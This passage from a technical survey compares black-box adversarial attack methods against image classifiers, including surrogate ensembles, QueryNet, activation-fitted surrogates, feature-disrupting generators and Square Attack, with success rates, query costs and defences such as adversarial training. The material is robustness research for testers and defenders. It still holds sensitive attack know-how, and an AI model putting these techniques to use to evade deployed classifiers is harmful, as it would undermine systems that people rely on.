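Most of the improvement required no information about the victim. Testing each perturbation on the tester's other models raised the score to 0.38, and the 200 queries added only 0.02. Choosing a surrogate for its general usefulness therefore worked better than choosing the one most similar to the victim. This adds to the doubts about using CKA to select surrogates.

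Adding surrogates helped even without careful selection. Three random surrogates scored slightly higher than the best-chosen single one. But against one transformer, 20 random surrogates scored lower (0.47) than three chosen ones (0.56).

The way an attack combines surrogates also matters. *Rethinking Model Ensemble in Transfer-based Adversarial Attacks* (2023) describes a method that searches for weaknesses common to all the surrogates, which increased the cosine similarity between their gradients and those of unseen victims. Wang and colleagues recommend surrogates that respond only to compact regions of the image, since a defended victim is more likely to ignore or smooth away changes elsewhere.

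### Surrogates that predict the victim's replies

A surrogate whose gradients are poor can still be useful if it predicts the victim's scores well. Chen, Huang and colleagues call these two kinds of agreement gradient similarity and prediction similarity. Their attack, QueryNet, uses both:

1. Make several perturbed versions of a picture, some from surrogate gradients and others by random search.
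2. Use all the surrogates to predict which version will do most damage.
3. Query the victim with that version only, and keep it if the victim's loss gets worse.
4. Retrain the surrogates on all the victim's replies so far, adjusting their designs as well as their weights.

The second step needs the surrogates to agree with the target on perturbed pictures, not only ordinary ones, so it helps that QueryNet trains them on the perturbed pictures it has already submitted.

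On CIFAR-10, the percentage reduction in queries was largest when the attack was easiest. Against a wide ResNet with a limit of 16/255, the average fell from 53 queries for random search alone to 16. It fell from 366 to 210 at 8/255 and from 1,372 to 1,103 at 4/255.

In the ImageNet tests, QueryNet trained its surrogates only once and saved just 3% to 10% of the queries. With three pretrained surrogates, it saved 43% to 50%. A surrogate built from the victim's replies can therefore be a weak replacement for one already trained on many photographs.

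These averages also depend on the size of the test. The CIFAR-10 surrogates learned from attacks on 10,000 pictures, so an average of 16 queries per picture gave them about 160,000 replies to learn from. A tester with 100 pictures would have far less training data. At 16/255, going from one surrogate to five cut the average from 16.9 queries to 13.3 but raised computing time from 0.8 to 8.9 GPU-hours.

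### Fitting a surrogate to the victim's activations

The victim's internal activations can be much better training material than its outputs. In *Exploiting Edge Features for Transferable Adversarial Attacks in Distributed Machine Learning*, Rossolini, Brau and colleagues (2025) trained a VGG16 surrogate on 5,000 CIFAR-10 images. In one version, they also trained it to reproduce the victim's activations at an intermediate layer. Perturbations limited to 8/255 transferred 96% of the time from this version, compared with 61% from the version trained without the activations.

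They also used the surrogates in GFCS against a ResNet-56, with an l2 limit of 1.0 and at most 100 queries. The table shows the success rates.

| Outputs used to train the surrogate | Without activations | With activations |
|---|---|---|
| Correct labels only | 67.4% | 95.7% |
| The victim's top labels | 66.3% | 93.5% |
| The victim's class scores | 69.6% | 96.7% |

Training the surrogate on the victim's outputs was hardly more useful than training it on the correct labels, while training it on the victim's activations raised the attack's success by 27 to 28 points. Part of this gain may come from better training rather than from matching the victim, because five thousand pictures are few for training a network from scratch and the activations carry much of what the victim learned from its larger training set. Fitting a second surrogate to the activations of an unrelated network would separate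 the two effects.

Under either explanation, low transfer from the first surrogate was a poor guide to what the victim shared with the second, even though the two surrogates had nearly the same design and training pictures.

### Attacking more general features

A tester without any access to the victim can try to disrupt features that many networks are likely to use. In *Boosting Generative Adversarial Transferability with Self-supervised Vision Transformer Features*, Wu, Tan and colleagues trained a generator, a network that produces perturbations, to change the internal features of two transformers trained without labels. One was DINO, which used contrastive learning, and the other was MAE, which used masked image modelling.

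With a limit of 10 brightness levels, the perturbations changed a ResNet-50's predictions on 81.7% of pictures and an Inception-v3's on 89.7%. The average over 12 victims was 79.5%, compared with 65.1% when the generator used only DINO and 66.4% when it used only MAE. This counts against a strict version of Li and colleagues' claim about training objectives, as the earlier CLIP result did, with the same caveat about larger perturbations.

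The high rates depended far more on the choice of attack than on whether the surrogate was trained without labels. An older generator method, CDA, averaged 75.6% with an ordinary supervised transformer as its surrogate. With that same transformer, CDA misled the ResNet-50 on 74.3% of pictures, while a third method, BIA, misled it on only 21.8%.

In *NAT*, Nakka and Alahi (2025) noticed that generators tend to disrupt only a few of a network's internal units. They trained a separate generator for each of 512 units in one layer of a VGG16 and kept the 40 that transferred best to another model. They tested these generators on 41 ImageNet networks, again with a limit of 10 brightness levels.

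| Victims | First generator | Any of 10 | Any of 40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 convolutional networks | 84.0% | 93.9% | 96.2% |
| 7 transformers | 25.0% | 44.9% | 53.5% |

The last two columns count a picture as a success if any attempt changed its label. If each attempt on the transformers succeeded independently on 25% of pictures, ten attempts would succeed on 94%, but the actual figure was less than half of that. Later generators were probably weaker, but the gap also suggests that many of them tend to fail on the same pictures. Repeated attempts with one surrogate are therefore a poor substitute for using a different one.

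### Searching without a surrogate

Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues (2019) found in *Square Attack* that a simple random search can be very effective. At each step, the attack changes a small square at a random position, using the full perturbation limit (*Evaluation of Four Black-box Adversarial Attacks and Some Query-efficient Improvement Analysis*, 2022). It keeps the change if it brings the victim closer to an error, and the squares shrink on a fixed schedule.

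Square Attack uses no gradients, so gradient masking doesn't affect it. On ImageNet, it needed between a third and just over half as many queries as the best earlier attack of its kind. On some benchmarks it even beat white-box attacks, which shows that gradient-based estimates of robustness can be poor.

Square Attack's results also provide a baseline for judging surrogates. In experiments by Chen, Huang and colleagues, with an l-infinity limit of 0.05 and up to 10,000 queries, it reduced the accuracy of three ImageNet networks to 0.2% or less. The average number of queries ranged from 27 for MNASNet to 132 for Inception-v3. In 2024 tests by Cheng and colleagues, which allowed at most 1,000 queries, it succeeded on 97.8% of pictures against MobileNet-v2 but only 71.0% against ViT-B/16.

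### Comparing the options

| Option | Access to the victim | Cost | If the surrogate is useless |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transfer from one surrogate | None | One attack on the surrogate per picture | Fails |
| Three chosen surrogates | None, or labels for 200 pictures | Transfer tests among the tester's own models | Fails if none of the available models matches |
| Measured weight (P-RGF) | Class scores | Average of 232–649 queries on ImageNet | Estimates the gradient from random directions |
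| First guess (P-BO) | Class scores | Average of 14–19 queries on CIFAR-10, 81–148 on ImageNet | Becomes ordinary Bayesian optimisation |
| Predicted replies (QueryNet) | Class scores | Average of 5–28 queries on CIFAR-10, 24–123 on ImageNet, plus training | Still has random-search candidates, but may choose bad ones |
| Surrogate fitted to activations | Activations for 5,000 pictures | Training one network | Can retrain it, if the activations are informative |
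| General features | None | Training generators on a large set of pictures | Fails |
| Square Attack | Class scores | Average of 27–132 queries on ImageNet | Needs no surrogate |

The query counts come from tests with different limits, victims and maximum numbers of queries, so small differences between rows mean little. The averages also leave out failed attacks, which can make a bad attack look efficient. Against ViT-B/16, repeated transfer attempts averaged 96 queries and succeeded on 25.6% of pictures, while Square Attack averaged 188 queries and succeeded on 71.0%. It would be fairer to give every attack the same number of queries and count the pictures on which it succeeds.

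When the attacker can see the victim's class scores, the safest choice is a method that measures how useful the surrogate is and can search without it, as P-BO does. GFCS has a weaker safeguard, because the random mixtures it falls back on also come from the surrogate. If the attacker gets no replies from the victim, it has no way to correct a bad surrogate, and the best protection is to use several surrogates that differ in design and training, including a slightly robust one. As with the deepfake detectors, the share of pictures on which at least one of them succeeds is only an upper bound.

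### What distinct features would protect against

A defender can't conclude from one failed transfer test that a network is robust. Repeated attempts with ResNet-152 as the surrogate misled ViT-B/16 on about a quarter of pictures, but Bayesian optimisation without any surrogate misled it on 86.7%, so the network had many weaknesses that the ResNet-152 attacks missed.

A direct search method such as Square Attack would work just as well on a network with features unlike those of any public model, because it never uses another network. The defender would only force the attacker to make more queries. In the P-BO experiments, removing the surrogate multiplied the average number of queries by about five on CIFAR-10, but by at most 1.3 on ImageNet in the low-resolution version.

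Adversarial training, by contrast, also protects against direct search. With a perturbation limit of 8/255 and at most 1,000 queries, Square Attack succeeded on 94% to 95% of pictures against ordinary CIFAR-10 networks and on 12% to 15% against three robust ones. P-BO with a robust surrogate succeeded on 27% to 36% of pictures against the same three robust networks, so Square Attack alone isn't a sufficient test of robustness.

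Withholding class scores also makes direct search harder. *Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion* (2026) notes that score-based attacks are generally stronger and harder to defend against than label-only attacks. According to Maho and colleagues, a label-only search typically needs thousands of queries to find a fairly small perturbation. But this protection comes from limiting what the attacker can see, so it would slow a direct search just as much on a network that shared all its features with public models.
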